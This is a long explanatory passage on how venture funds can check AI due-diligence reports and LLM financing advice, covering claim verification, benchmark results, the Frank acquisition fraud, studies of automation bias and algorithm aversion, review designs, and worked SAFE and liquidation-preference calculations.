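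The reviewer should therefore recompute each important figure from the original numbers and check its period, definition and unit. A fund could copy a grading rule from a different benchmark also called *FrontierFinance* (2026), which gives an answer zero if it uses the wrong filing or fiscal year or mixes periods, however good the rest is. A correct total can also come from a faulty method. *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and Katz, 2026) graded both the steps and the answers for 928 research tasks, and found that a correct final answer was a useful but imperfect sign of sound steps.

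Ownership needs the same treatment. Lawyers reconcile a company's list of shareholders with the documents that created the shares, a process they call a tie-out. According to *Does It Tie Out?* (2025), this can mean going through thousands of pages of share purchases, option grants and board approvals before a deal closes, and LLMs that are good at summarising still struggle to do it reliably. For example, if the founders hold 8 million shares and an investor holds 2 million, the investor owns 20%. If the data room also contains promises of 1 million shares to employees, the investor's stake will fall to 18.2% once those shares are issued. A report based only on the shareholder list would give 20% and cite a valid source.

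### Finding what the report leaves out

None of the checks so far can find a missing fact, because they all start from something the report contains. The dental company's report might never mention that 30 clinics cancelled last year. To catch such omissions, the reviewer can list what the fund needs to know before opening the report. For a software company, the list might include how many customers left, how much revenue comes from the largest customer, who owns the code, how many months of cash are left, and whether a founder has recently quit. The reviewer then looks for each answer in the report and marks the questions it doesn't address.

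A tool can make this easier by showing its gaps. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* describes a system that turns to commercial databases when the official register has no data, and records a gap instead of letting the LLM guess. LEXI's model has instructions to return "not found" when a document doesn't contain an answer, and its report stage leaves a topic empty when the lawyers have no relevant finding. But an empty lawsuits topic could mean that there are no lawsuits or that the company never uploaded the papers, so the reviewer has to ask the company.

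Sentences such as "no litigation found" need extra care because they look like findings but often have no source to open. The reviewer should ask which names and databases the tool searched and repeat the search for the company's former name and the founders' previous companies.

### How many claims to check

*DealsFlow* reports contained an average of 12 cited claims. If one of the 12 is unsupported and a reviewer checks three at random, there is a 75% chance they will miss it. If they check six, the chance is still 50%.

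The reviewer can first mark the claims that would lead the fund to decline, pay less or ask for different terms if they were false. They should do this before opening any sources, because claims that are easy to check may otherwise start to look important. They then check every marked claim and a random sample of the rest. Choosing all the checks at random works badly here because it treats all 12 claims as equally important. If five of the 12 are marked, five checks cover every claim that could change the decision, and two more from the other seven give some idea of how reliable the tool is.

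There is little reason to check only a sample of the claims in a report this short. The analysts spent seven minutes per report on verification, or about 35 seconds per claim if they opened every source.

Sampling is more useful for a long report. If a report has 120 claims, 20 of them decisive, and each check takes five minutes because many sources are contracts, checking everything takes ten hours. Checking the 20 decisive claims and a sample of 20 from the other 100 takes three hours and 20 minutes. If ten of the other 100 are wrong, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer who finds an error in the sample should then check the remaining 80. If only one is wrong, the sample will probably miss it, but by definition that error wouldn't have changed the decision on its own.

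Ten hours is short compared with the 118 hours that due diligence took on an average deal in the survey by Gompers and colleagues. A fund that is about to invest can therefore check every claim, and check only a sample for companies it is still considering.

### How 2026 models score on financial research

Independent tests show that even the best models still make many mistakes, though a better model might need less checking. Vals AI's test has 927 questions about listed companies, and an answer gets no points if it misses any fact the graders consider essential. As of 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%. The best score is lower when only perfect answers count, and Vals reports it as both 50.88% and 55.79%, apparently because it updated only one of the figures. Vals has since replaced this version of the test.

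The scores vary much more between tasks than between the leading models. These are the best results by any model on five kinds of question:

| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Summarising and comparing what companies disclose | 83.4% |
| Extracting and calculating reported figures | 81.8% |
| Valuing a company against similar listed ones | 52.0% |
| Valuing a company against past acquisitions | 49.8% |
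| Building a financial model | 34.5% |

A reviewer can therefore spend less time on a report's summary of a document than on its valuation or forecast.

Zhang and colleagues, who work for the financial AI company Samaya AI, scored AI answers by the share of finance experts' criteria they met. Claude Fable 5 met 49.2%, the best result for a general model. Samaya's system came first with 56.0%, but Samaya also wrote the test. Even the best systems met only 33% of the criteria for finding and screening companies and 39% for research on sectors and the wider economy. A venture report needs both, for instance to list competitors or estimate the size of a market. Some of these questions have more than one reasonable answer, so a system can lose points for choosing different competitors than the expert did.

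An answer can miss a criterion by getting a fact wrong or by leaving it out, so a score of 49% does not mean that half of what these systems write is false. The 84% in the *DealsFlow* study measures only whether sources support the claims a report makes, so a report can score well on it and still leave out half of what an expert would include. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test of research agents that used a similar measure, with results from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

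Good writing can also hide factual errors from graders. *AgenticFinBench* first scored answers on how well they met the request, then checked the individual claims. The fact check lowered the leading system's score by 7.58 points and moved it from first place to fourth. The agents also struggled to explain how an event would affect a company's profits or share price, to compare financial data on a consistent basis, and to justify their conclusions. In *FinCosmos* (2026), agents had to work out a user's investment strategy and test it on market data. None completed the whole job. Some used unverified data or tested the strategy with prices that would not yet have been known, and their reports were as convincing as correct ones. *FinCosmos* has only ten tasks, and most of the agents' turns reached a five-minute limit.

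The software around a model matters as much as the model. In Samaya's tests, GPT 5.5 met 20.7% of the criteria with web search alone and 43.5% with a set of financial research tools. A fund should therefore test the product it is buying rather than rely on results for the model inside it.

Professional analysts still write better reports than AI research agents, at least on listed companies. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared the two. The agents' reports were consistently "fair" and had less depth, although the assumptions were clearer in one agent's reports.

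There is less evidence on contracts and other private documents. Hübers and colleagues tested how well LEXI sorts documents, using two real German data rooms with 149 files in total. The best setup's first choice of category was right for 98% of the files in one data room and 95% in the other. An expert also checked 41 answers that LEXI had extracted and found them all correct, but in a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%. Nobody has formally tested the stage that drafts the report.

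All of these financial benchmarks use companies that are far better documented than startups. A young company has few filings, so a tool has to rely more on the company's pitch deck and website. We don't yet know how 2026 models compare on that kind of evidence.

### What documents cannot settle

A report can leave some questions unanswered even if every claim in it has a good source. A document can show that a founder ran a company for four years, but not how she treated her staff when the money ran out. To find that out, the investor has to speak to people who worked with her, including some she didn't suggest. Customer references are selective too, since a founder will name her happiest customers. An AI tool can transcribe the calls and compare the answers, but it can't tell whether the person on the phone is related to the founder.

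Documents can also be fake, and a check can confirm a false number. This happened when the bank JPMorgan bought Frank, a startup that helped US students apply for financial aid. The deal was an acquisition rather than a venture investment. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes the fraud in *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison* (2025), without mentioning an AI due-diligence tool.

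In 2021, Frank's chief executive, Charlie Javice, told JPMorgan that the company had 4.25 million users. She defined a user as someone who had signed up for an account and given Frank their first name, last name, email address and phone number. Frank actually had about 300,000 users. When JPMorgan asked to verify the number, Javice and another executive, Olivier Amar, asked Frank's director of engineering to generate an artificial list of users. He questioned whether this was legal and refused. Javice then hired an outside data scientist to make the list.

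Javice gave the list to an outside vendor that both sides had agreed on. The vendor correctly told JPMorgan that the list had more than 4.25 million rows. JPMorgan then bought Frank for $175 million. Meanwhile, Javice and Amar bought data on 4.5 million real students for $105,000. When JPMorgan later asked for the users' details for a marketing campaign, Javice handed over purchased data.

The campaign exposed the fraud. Entrepreneur's *A Fintech Startup Founder Was Just Sentenced to 7 Years in Prison* reports that JPMorgan's messages to more than 70% of the addresses were undeliverable. Fortune (2025) adds that very few recipients opened the emails that arrived. A jury convicted Javice and Amar in March 2025. The judge sentenced Javice to 85 months in prison and ordered her and Amar to repay $287.5 million.

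The independent vendor accurately counted 4.25 million rows in the file, but that count didn't show that 4.25 million people had opened accounts. Contacting a random sample of the supposed users before JPMorgan signed would have exposed the false number, and the vendor could have done this without showing the bank any names. Even if the list had included all of Frank's real users, they would have made up only about 7% of it, or about 14 people in a sample of 200.

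The message should have asked each person whether they had opened a Frank account. Counting delivered emails would have caught an invented list, but a purchased list contains real people, some with working addresses. JPMorgan could also have drawn the sample from Frank's live database, with the date of each sign-up and login, rather than from a file Javice supplied. A private conversation with the director of engineering might have helped too, although he might not have told a buyer what he knew.

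A startup with 40 business customers is much easier to check. The investor gets the full list, picks five names at random and calls them on phone numbers the investor has found independently. If half of the customers were invented, the chance of picking five real ones would be about 2%.

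## Keeping the reviewer's judgment independent

A reviewer who has checked a tool's report has usually also seen its verdict on the startup, which makes it hard to judge the company independently. Suppose a tool scores a startup 45 out of 100, and a partner reads the file and declines to invest. Her signature doesn't show whether she would have found the same weaknesses without the tool or looked for weaknesses because of the score.

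Automation bias can occur without laziness, because a busy partner who knows that the tool is usually right saves time by accepting its recommendations without much checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on why professionals reject a machine's advice. Professionals tolerate fewer errors from an algorithm, doubt that it can handle subjective questions, and sometimes see it as a threat to their authority.

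How often a partner agrees with the tool isn't enough to identify either problem, because it may be sensible to follow an accurate tool 95% of the time but not to follow a useless one even half the time. Evidence from retail financial advice suggests that asking partners whether they trust the tool doesn't help much either. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, ran three experiments with 1,176 participants. They followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, but most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser.

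### The MIT Solve experiment

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, provides the closest evidence on startup screening. In 2024 they ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that finds and funds startups working on social problems. They randomly selected 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to a competition on access to healthcare. The screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 community screeners, mostly business students. Each screened 10 to 30 proposals, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each.

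A proposal had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners consider three of them objective: whether the proposal has reached the prototype stage, addresses the competition's question, and depends on technology. They consider the other two subjective: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

For some proposals, the screeners worked without advice. For others, they saw whether GPT-4 recommended a pass or a fail on each criterion, or saw the recommendation together with a written reason. Each screener worked in two of these three conditions, which the researchers assigned at random. The table shows the share of proposals the screeners passed:

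| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |
| **All proposals** | **68.3%** | **61.8%** | **56.8%** |

Overall, screeners who had GPT-4's advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who didn't. Adding reasons to the recommendation made no clear difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass or a fail on objective criteria, but when it recommended a fail on subjective criteria, reasons raised agreement by a further 12 points. Experts were influenced too, and their pass rate on these proposals fell by about 12 points with the recommendation alone and by about 27 with reasons added.

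A likely explanation is that a screener can look up whether a prototype exists but not whether a proposal deserves someone's time, so a well-written argument has more influence on the second question. But the argument isn't a record of how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. As Lane and colleagues point out, the model generates both by predicting text, and it may give a different recommendation if someone runs the same proposal again.

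The experiment could not measure directly whether the screeners decided correctly, because nobody knows which of the 48 proposals deserved to pass. The researchers chose to make GPT-4 strict, requiring a score of 75% on every criterion, because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48. The extra failures may therefore have brought the screeners closer to what the organisers wanted, or they may have eliminated some good proposals.

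Lane and colleagues had a separate group of MIT Solve judges rate the same proposals. Without advice, the proposals that screeners passed scored 0.15 points higher on innovativeness than the ones they failed. The gap was 0.37 points when screeners saw the recommendation alone and 0.31 when they also saw reasons. There were similar gains from advice on feasibility, impact and fit with the competition. Lane and colleagues conclude that the recommendation alone worked best, but adding reasons did slightly better on feasibility, and they report no direct test of the two against each other. The judges' ratings are opinions and don't show which startups will succeed, but they are some evidence that following the advice improved the screening, even though the screeners were clearly deferring to it.

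The results also show that a signature is weak evidence of who made the judgment. Screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation 54% of the time when they didn't see it, 73% when they saw it without reasons, and 75% when they saw it with reasons. So roughly a quarter of the matching decisions in the advised groups would not have matched if the screeners had worked alone. Nobody could identify these decisions from the files. A log of screening times wouldn't identify them either, because the advised screeners took about as long as the others, although the countdown may have evened out the times.

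### Following rejections but not recommendations

Experts may also rely more on a tool's advice against investing than on its advice to invest. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, Basu, Dennis and colleagues combined two randomised experiments with a field study and interviews to study how experts evaluate investments in financial technology. An AI's advice not to invest significantly changed the experts' evaluations, while its advice to invest had no significant effect.

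The researchers attribute this to what the experts thought an AI could know. Some criteria are explicit, such as whether a company has published its financial targets. Others depend on tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words, such as a sense of whether a team's vision is realistic. The experts believed that explicit criteria alone could give an AI a good reason to reject a company, but that a good reason to invest also required tacit knowledge, which they thought the AI lacked. A recommendation to invest therefore prompted them to examine the company themselves, and they often disagreed with the AI. Advice from other people didn't produce the same pattern, so a general fear of losses can't explain it.

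An earlier paper by the same group, *Human Decision Making in AI Augmented Systems* (Basu, Garimella and colleagues), studied initial coin offerings, in which startups raise money by selling crypto tokens. On the rating website ICObench, an AI agent first rated each offering out of 5 based on observable facts. Experts who could see that rating then gave their own. The data cover 2,783 offerings from 2017 and 2018, with 9,339 expert ratings in the main analysis. When the AI's rating was 4.3 or lower, each additional point was associated with about 1.1 more points from the experts. Above 4.3, the researchers found no significant relationship.

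The second result is weaker than it sounds because ratings above 4.3 differ by at most 0.7 points, which leaves little variation for estimating an effect. The estimate was −2.0 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +2, so the data are consistent with no influence or a strong influence in either direction. The randomised experiments are better evidence for the asymmetry because the researchers controlled what advice people saw.

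The ICObench study is more worrying because the experts were following rejections from a tool whose ratings had almost no predictive value. The researchers counted an offering as successful if its token still had a non-zero price a year later, which fewer than one in five did. The AI's ratings were about as good as guessing at telling these successes from failures, and the experts did only slightly better. Gies College of Business' *Does artificial intelligence bias human decision making?* (2020), which describes an early version of the research, adds that experts often objected when the AI rated a weak project too high but overwhelmingly agreed when it rated a good one too low.

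The MIT Solve results fit this pattern only in part. Advice to pass a proposal raised the pass rate from 78.0% to 88.4%, which removed nearly half of the failures. Proportionally, that effect is at least as strong as the effect of advice to fail on subjective criteria. But among the experts, advice to pass that came with reasons raised the pass rate by only about 3 points, which could be chance. The asymmetry may therefore be mostly a habit of experts, and a fund should check whether its own partners have it.

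If they do, the tool can leave a fund with fewer good startups than it would have found without one. Suppose a partner reviews 200 startups, 20 of them good. The tool recommends 42, including 12 of the good ones. Working alone, the partner would pass three quarters of the good startups and a fifth of the weak ones, whatever the tool thinks of them. With the tool, she ignores its recommendations to invest, but its rejections halve the number she passes:

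| | Startups | Passed without the tool | Passed with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, tool recommends | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Good, tool rejects | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Weak, tool recommends | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Weak, tool rejects | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| **Total passed** | | **51** | **33** |

Her precision rises from 29% to 36% because the tool helps her drop 15 weak startups, but she now passes 12 of the 20 good ones instead of 15. She accepts the tool's mistaken rejections and discounts its recommendations. As a result, she still misses the three good startups that the tool recommended and she would have turned down by herself, where it could have helped her most.

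A lender might be happy with this trade, since it loses more from a bad loan than it gains from a good one, but a venture fund probably wouldn't be, because one of the three lost companies might have repaid the whole fund.

### When a better tool reduces effort

Even a good tool can make people careless. The evidence comes from hiring. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to show how this could happen. Suppose a recruiter will make the effort to check a candidate properly only if her risk of error would otherwise be above 20%. If the tool leaves her 75% sure of the answer, she checks, because her risk of error is 25%. If it leaves her 85% sure, she accepts its answer. Checking always gives the right result in the model, so the recruiter with the weaker tool makes no mistakes, while the one with the stronger tool is wrong 15% of the time.

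Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters for an experiment. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew how good each candidate was at mathematics. Some recruiters received recommendations from a tool that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and the others worked without one. Those with a tool knew how accurate it was and practised with it on eight applications. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions.

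Recruiters with a tool that was 85% accurate made less accurate decisions than those with one that was 75% accurate. Those with the weaker tool spent more time and effort on the applications and were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who were better able to improve on the tool's advice when they made the effort.

This doesn't mean a fund should buy a worse tool. A recruiter can learn a lot about someone's mathematical ability by reading an application more carefully, but a partner who spends another hour on a young startup may be no closer to knowing whether it will succeed. If extra effort adds little, a weaker tool leads to worse decisions. The experiment is more relevant to checks where effort helps, such as comparing a revenue figure with the payment account. Reviewers may start skipping those checks after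 the fund switches to a more accurate tool.

### What bankers added to an AI's advice

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment on retail investment advice to study how a human adviser changes the advice and how customers respond. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a model on more than a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time on new loans.

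They then asked 27 bankers to assess ten loans each, from a set of 24, before and after seeing the model's risk rating. The bankers could earn €10 for a correct recommendation. Their recommendations moved closer to the model's after they saw the rating, but 30% of their final recommendations still differed from the model's. On average, the final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could easily be chance, so giving the bankers the final say did not measurably improve the advice.

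Involving a banker made the AI's advice more persuasive. The researchers gave customers at two branches money to invest and randomly told them that their advice came from an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker. The last two groups received the same advice under different labels. Customers followed advice from the banker and the AI together more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially on riskier loans. They followed it about as closely when the label left out the AI. An online experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable trusting a human, but the researchers found no evidence that people expected a human's involvement to make the advice more accurate.

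The customers benefited from following the advice, since seven of the ten recommendations they saw were right. They would presumably have followed bad advice from a banker just as willingly. Similarly, if a partner at a fund forwards a tool's recommendation under her own name, her colleagues may give it more weight than if it had come directly from the tool, even if she has added nothing.

### The case against human review

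If reviewers tend to defer to a tool and don't improve its advice when they disagree, a fund might do better without them. The broadest evidence for this view is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the people and increase it when the people were better.

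Later findings are more mixed. Yang and colleagues found no significant loss when bankers had the final say. They cite a 2024 study by Lu and Zhang in which people improved an AI's results when given suitable information and clear explanations. But they also cite studies in which doctors, judges and supply-chain workers discounted AI advice, which may have made the results worse than the AI's alone.

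Such losses are easy to explain for yes-or-no decisions, where every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrides it in 20. If 12 of the overrides are right, the number of correct decisions rises to 84, but if only 8 are right, it falls to 76. The reviewer helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. That is a demanding standard when the tool is right 80% of the time, and to meet it the reviewer has to recognise which cases the tool got wrong.

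In venture capital, counting decisions like this can be misleading, because one correct override can make up for many mistaken ones. The review's finding also suggests that partners' review is likely to help if they pick startups better on their own than the tool does, but a fund that has never measured its partners' judgment can't assume that they do.

Discretion is most likely to help when the reviewer has information the tool lacks. In the German lending experiment, the bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan that the model used, such as the borrower's income and the loan's purpose, so they had little to add except a different opinion. A partner who has met the founder or called a former colleague may have more to add. A fund could therefore require every override to name a fact that the tool's inputs omitted or the tool got wrong. A reviewer could cite "the largest customer told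 us on Tuesday that it is leaving" but not "the market feels crowded".

Such a rule could exclude some accurate judgments, because venture investors often act on impressions they can't put into words. The fund can allow overrides based on instinct but record them separately and eventually compare their results. No study covered here has tested such a rule in a venture fund. The argument is also only about accuracy. A fund may keep a person in charge for legal reasons, or because its investors expect somebody to answer for the decision.

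### Scoring the startup first

The simplest way to preserve a reviewer's independent opinion is to record it before they see the tool's score. The reviewer reads the deck, enters a score and a sentence or two of reasons, and locks the entry. The software then shows the tool's score, and the reviewer can change their own but has to say why. If this takes one extra minute per startup, it adds less than two hours for 100 decks.

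Several MIT Solve screeners asked for something like this in interviews after the experiment, but Lane and colleagues did not test it. Yang and colleagues had all of their bankers judge each loan first, so the experiment can't show whether judging first improved their decisions. The nearest test in venture capital is de Klerk (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital*, in which seven people at the Dutch investor InnovationQuarter evaluated pitch decks with a tool called Deckmatch. Set-ups in which the people and the tool worked in sequence or interactively looked more effective but slightly slower than leaving the search to the tool. The sample is too small to support much more than running a larger test.

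There is also a case for showing reviewers the tool's advice before they score. People who have committed to an answer can be slow to change it, even when the advice is good. Outside venture capital, people who saw an algorithm's advice before making a financial decision underreacted less to new information than people who saw it after an initial decision. Scoring first therefore protects against automation bias but may worsen algorithm aversion. Which problem matters more depends on how good the tool is.

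Even if scoring first doesn't improve any decisions, it lets the fund measure how much the tool influences its reviewers. Suppose a partner scores 100 startups and then sees the tool's scores. If she lowers her score for 30 of the 40 startups that the tool scored lower than she did, but raises it for only 5 of the 40 that it scored higher, she is following the tool more often when it is more negative than she is, which is the lopsided pattern that Basu and colleagues describe. The fund couldn't learn this from her final scores alone.

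The reviewer also has to avoid learning the tool's decision in other ways, such as from a folder labelled "rejected". When a fund checks a sample of rejected startups, it can mix 50 of them with 50 that passed and remove the labels. This adds no reading time, because someone has to read the 50 that passed anyway.

### Withholding the reasons

The fund can also show the tool's score without its written reasons. This change has been tested more directly than the others discussed here. The MIT Solve experiment compared recommendations with and without reasons, and leaving the reasons out reduced the tool's influence on subjective questions by 12 percentage points. The experiment didn't test showing the reasons after the reviewer has formed a view, and it didn't establish whether withholding them improves decisions.

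Withholding everything would make the tool harder to check. If it fails a startup for having no product, the reviewer needs to know that so they can check the company's website. A reasonable compromise is to show the reasons for factual scores and their sources immediately, but hold back the reasons for scores on vision or founder quality until the reviewer has entered their own scores. Lane and colleagues similarly suggest giving direct, data-based reasons for objective criteria and more tentative ones for subjective criteria.

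Reasons can also help a reviewer disagree. When GPT-4 gave reasons for failing a proposal on objective criteria, the screeners who clicked around the application most were more likely to override it. The researchers see this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But they didn't assign screeners to click more, so those who did may have been looking for evidence because they already disagreed.

### Varying who sees the advice

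A fund can copy the design of these experiments to find out how much a tool influences the fund's reviewers. For each startup, the software decides at random whether the reviewer sees the tool's advice. After a few months, the fund compares how often reviewers agreed with the tool when they could see its advice and when they couldn't.

The number of decisions a fund makes limits this test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point change like the one at MIT Solve, a fund would need roughly 450 decisions in each group, and more if the same few people make all of them. The effect on proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds was more than twice as large, so about 85 decisions in each group would be enough to detect it. A small fund should therefore run the test on startups that the tool scored low on subjective grounds.

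In another design, the reviewer and the tool each reach an answer without access to the other's. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Outside of investing, this design made better use of an AI's correct answers than showing people its advice, because people who disagree with correct advice often stick to their own answer.

It can also save work. MIT Solve normally has two people screen every proposal independently and discuss the ones they disagree on, so 100 proposals take 200 readings. If the tool replaced one screener and agreed with the other 54% of the time, as it did with screeners who hadn't seen its advice, a second person would have to read only the 46 proposals on which they disagreed, for a total of 146 readings. But no second person would check the proposals on which the screener and the tool made the same mistake.

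### Planting errors and limiting the caseload

A fund can test whether reviewers are checking the tool's reports by planting errors in some of them and counting how many the reviewers catch. It might label annual revenue as monthly, or cite an article that doesn't support the claim. If a reviewer catches 4 of 10 planted errors, they probably miss a large share of the real ones too. If they also found 6 real errors in the same reports, those reports may contain about 15 in total, assuming the planted errors were about as hard to spot. This estimate is rough because, with only ten planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

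Planted errors appear to be untested as a way to improve startup reviews. They may help, because Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who knew their tool was often wrong paid more attention. But Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found in four experiments that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes that even someone with little expertise would recognise. A fund that plants absurd errors may therefore teach its reviewers to ignore a good tool. The errors should resemble the ones the tool makes, and reviewers should know that the fund plants some. The fund should plant them in copies of old reports, where missing one can't make a founder lose an investment.

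Limiting how many startups a reviewer handles per day might also reduce automation bias, but this hasn't been tested. One reason to try it is that fatigue reduced US investors' interest in female founders in Zhang's experiment. Another is that MIT Solve screeners decided about 25 seconds faster per proposal in the second half of a session, and their pass rate was about 5 percentage points lower. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions, so the advice doesn't explain these changes, but practice might explain them as well as fatigue does.

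Neither study suggests a specific limit. A fund can look for one in its own records by comparing decisions made early and late in the day, as long as the software presents the startups in random order. If reviewers work down the tool's ranking instead, they will read the weakest startups last, so a falling approval rate won't be evidence of fatigue.

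## Checking AI advice on how to finance a startup

After a fund decides to back a company, it negotiates the terms of the investment with the founders, and both sides can now ask an LLM whether to sign a draft deal. A reviewer can check much of the answer in a spreadsheet, unlike a score for founder quality. But the reviewer also has to know whom the advice is for, because a term that gains the investor $2 million usually costs the founders and other shareholders $2 million.

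### Four ways to put money into a startup

An investor can buy shares at an agreed price, which in venture deals are usually preferred shares that pay out before the common shares held by founders and employees. A SAFE is a contract in which the investor pays now for shares that the company will issue at a later funding round. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, and ordinary debt is a loan that the company repays with interest.

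| | Ownership | Control | Payout if the company is sold or closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred shares | Known at closing | Often board seats and vetoes | After debts, before common shares |
| SAFE | None until it converts | Usually none | After debts, level with preferred shares |
| Convertible note | None until it converts | Whatever the contract gives | As a debt, before SAFEs and shares |
| Ordinary debt | None | Limits set in the loan contract | Before SAFEs and shares |

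Preferred shares can give investors extensive control. NVCA's *Term Sheet* (2019), a template from the US National Venture Capital Association, lets investors elect directors. It also requires their consent before the company sells itself, issues shares that rank equal to or above theirs, or takes on debt (sometimes only debt above a set amount).

SAFEs made up more than 90% of pre-seed fundraises in 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report*. They have no interest and no repayment date, and the two sides usually negotiate only one number, according to Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide*. The SEC, the US securities regulator, cautions in its *Investor Bulletin* for crowdfunding investors that a SAFE is not a current stake in the company and may never become one. If the company makes enough money that it never raises capital again, and nobody buys it, it may never have to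 issue the shares.

A founder who wants cash this month and no new board member has good reasons to choose a SAFE. An investor looking at the same company may want preferred shares for the vetoes, or a note because it ranks ahead of a SAFE if the company fails. So the right answer to "Is a SAFE a good way to raise $3 million?" depends on who the client is. An LLM answer that doesn't account for this either favors one side or averages the two.

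### Pre-money and post-money caps

In a SAFE, the company and the investor usually negotiate the valuation cap, the highest company valuation at which the investor's money turns into shares. Suppose a company whose founders hold all 10 million shares raises $3 million on SAFEs with a $10 million cap. If a founder asks how much of the company she has sold, an LLM might divide 3 by 10 and answer 30%.

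That is correct if the cap is post-money, because the $10 million then includes the money raised on SAFEs. If the cap is pre-money, the $10 million is the company's value before that money arrives. The SAFE holders then get 3/13 of the company, or 23.1%.

Later, new investors pay $5 million for 20% of the company, at a pre-money valuation of $20 million. If the company doesn't set aside new shares for employees, every existing stake shrinks by a fifth:

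| | Post-money cap | Pre-money cap |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share for SAFE holders | $0.70 | $1.00 |
| Shares they receive | 4,285,714 | 3,000,000 |
| SAFE holders before the new round | 30% | 23.1% |
| Founders before the new round | 70% | 76.9% |
| SAFE holders after the new round | 24% | 18.5% |
| **Founders after the new round** | **56%** | **61.5%** |

The 5.5-percentage-point difference is worth about $1.4 million at the new round's valuation. Everything else in the two deals is the same, including the name of the contract. Y Combinator published the original pre-money SAFE in 2013 and replaced it with the post-money version in 2018, so an LLM's training text probably contains many explanations of both.

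The figures before the new round come from Wilson Sonsini's *Why Are Post-Money SAFEs Worse Than Pre-Money SAFEs For Founders?*, in which the company raises the $3 million in three steps of $1 million. With a pre-money cap, the first investor's stake falls from 9.1% to 7.7% as the other two invest. With a post-money cap, it stays at 10% and the founders bear all of the dilution. The firm therefore advises founders to use pre-money SAFEs where they can. Y Combinator's *Download the Safe* argues that the post-money version has a huge advantage for both sides, because they can immediately calculate how much of the company has been sold. Carta's *YC's Post-Money SAFE Changed How Pre-Seed Fundraising Works* acknowledges this clarity but says the post-money version favours investors. Y Combinator invests in startups and Wilson Sonsini sells legal services to them, so an LLM that repeats either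 source's advice also repeats its point of view.

The comparison also assumes that the cap would be $10 million either way. A founder could accept a post-money SAFE and ask for a $13 million cap, which gives the SAFE holders the same 23.1% if the company raises exactly $3 million. If it raises $4 million, they get 30.8%, compared with 28.6% under the $10 million pre-money cap. Good advice would therefore cover how much the founder expects to raise and what cap she could get for accepting a post-money SAFE, as well as which version is friendlier to her.

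### Participating and non-participating preferences

In the second example, an investor pays $5 million for 20% of a company and has a 1x liquidation preference, meaning a right to get back the $5 million before common shareholders receive anything. The company later sells for $15 million and has no debts or other preferred shares.

If the preference is non-participating, the investor takes either the $5 million or 20% of the sale price, whichever is larger. Since 20% is only $3 million, the investor takes the $5 million and everyone else gets $10 million. If the preference is participating, the investor takes the $5 million plus 20% of the remaining $10 million, for a total of $7 million, and everyone else gets $8 million.

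An LLM can explain liquidation preferences fluently, apply the usual kind and be wrong by $2 million. NVCA's template contains both versions as alternatives, plus a third in which participation stops at a chosen multiple of the investment. "Standard NVCA terms" therefore doesn't settle the question. The size of the difference depends on the sale price:

| Sale price | Non-participating | Participating up to 2x | Fully participating |
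|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $15 million | $5 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| $40 million | $8 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $20 million | $24 million |

In a $100 million sale, the investor with the 2x limit does better by converting to common shares and taking 20% of the proceeds. Full participation gives the investor at most $4 million more than the non-participating version. That amount is small in a very successful sale, but in a modest one it can be a large part of what the founders take home.

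Participation is now rare in the US. Cooley's *Record $85.7 Billion Invested; Up Rounds Remain Strong* (2026) reports that 96.4% of the financings the law firm handled in the second quarter of 2026 had non-participating preferred shares and 95.8% had a 1x preference. An LLM that always assumed non-participating shares would be right about 96 times in 100, and a reviewer who tested it on ten ordinary deals would probably find no mistake, so the test deals should include some with unusual terms. They should also come from the right country, since Morrison Foerster's *2025 Global VC Terms Report* (2025) describes deals in Asia as more favourable to investors and mentions preferences above 1x in mainland China and Japan. With a 2x non-participating preference, the investor in the example would take $10 million of the $15 million.

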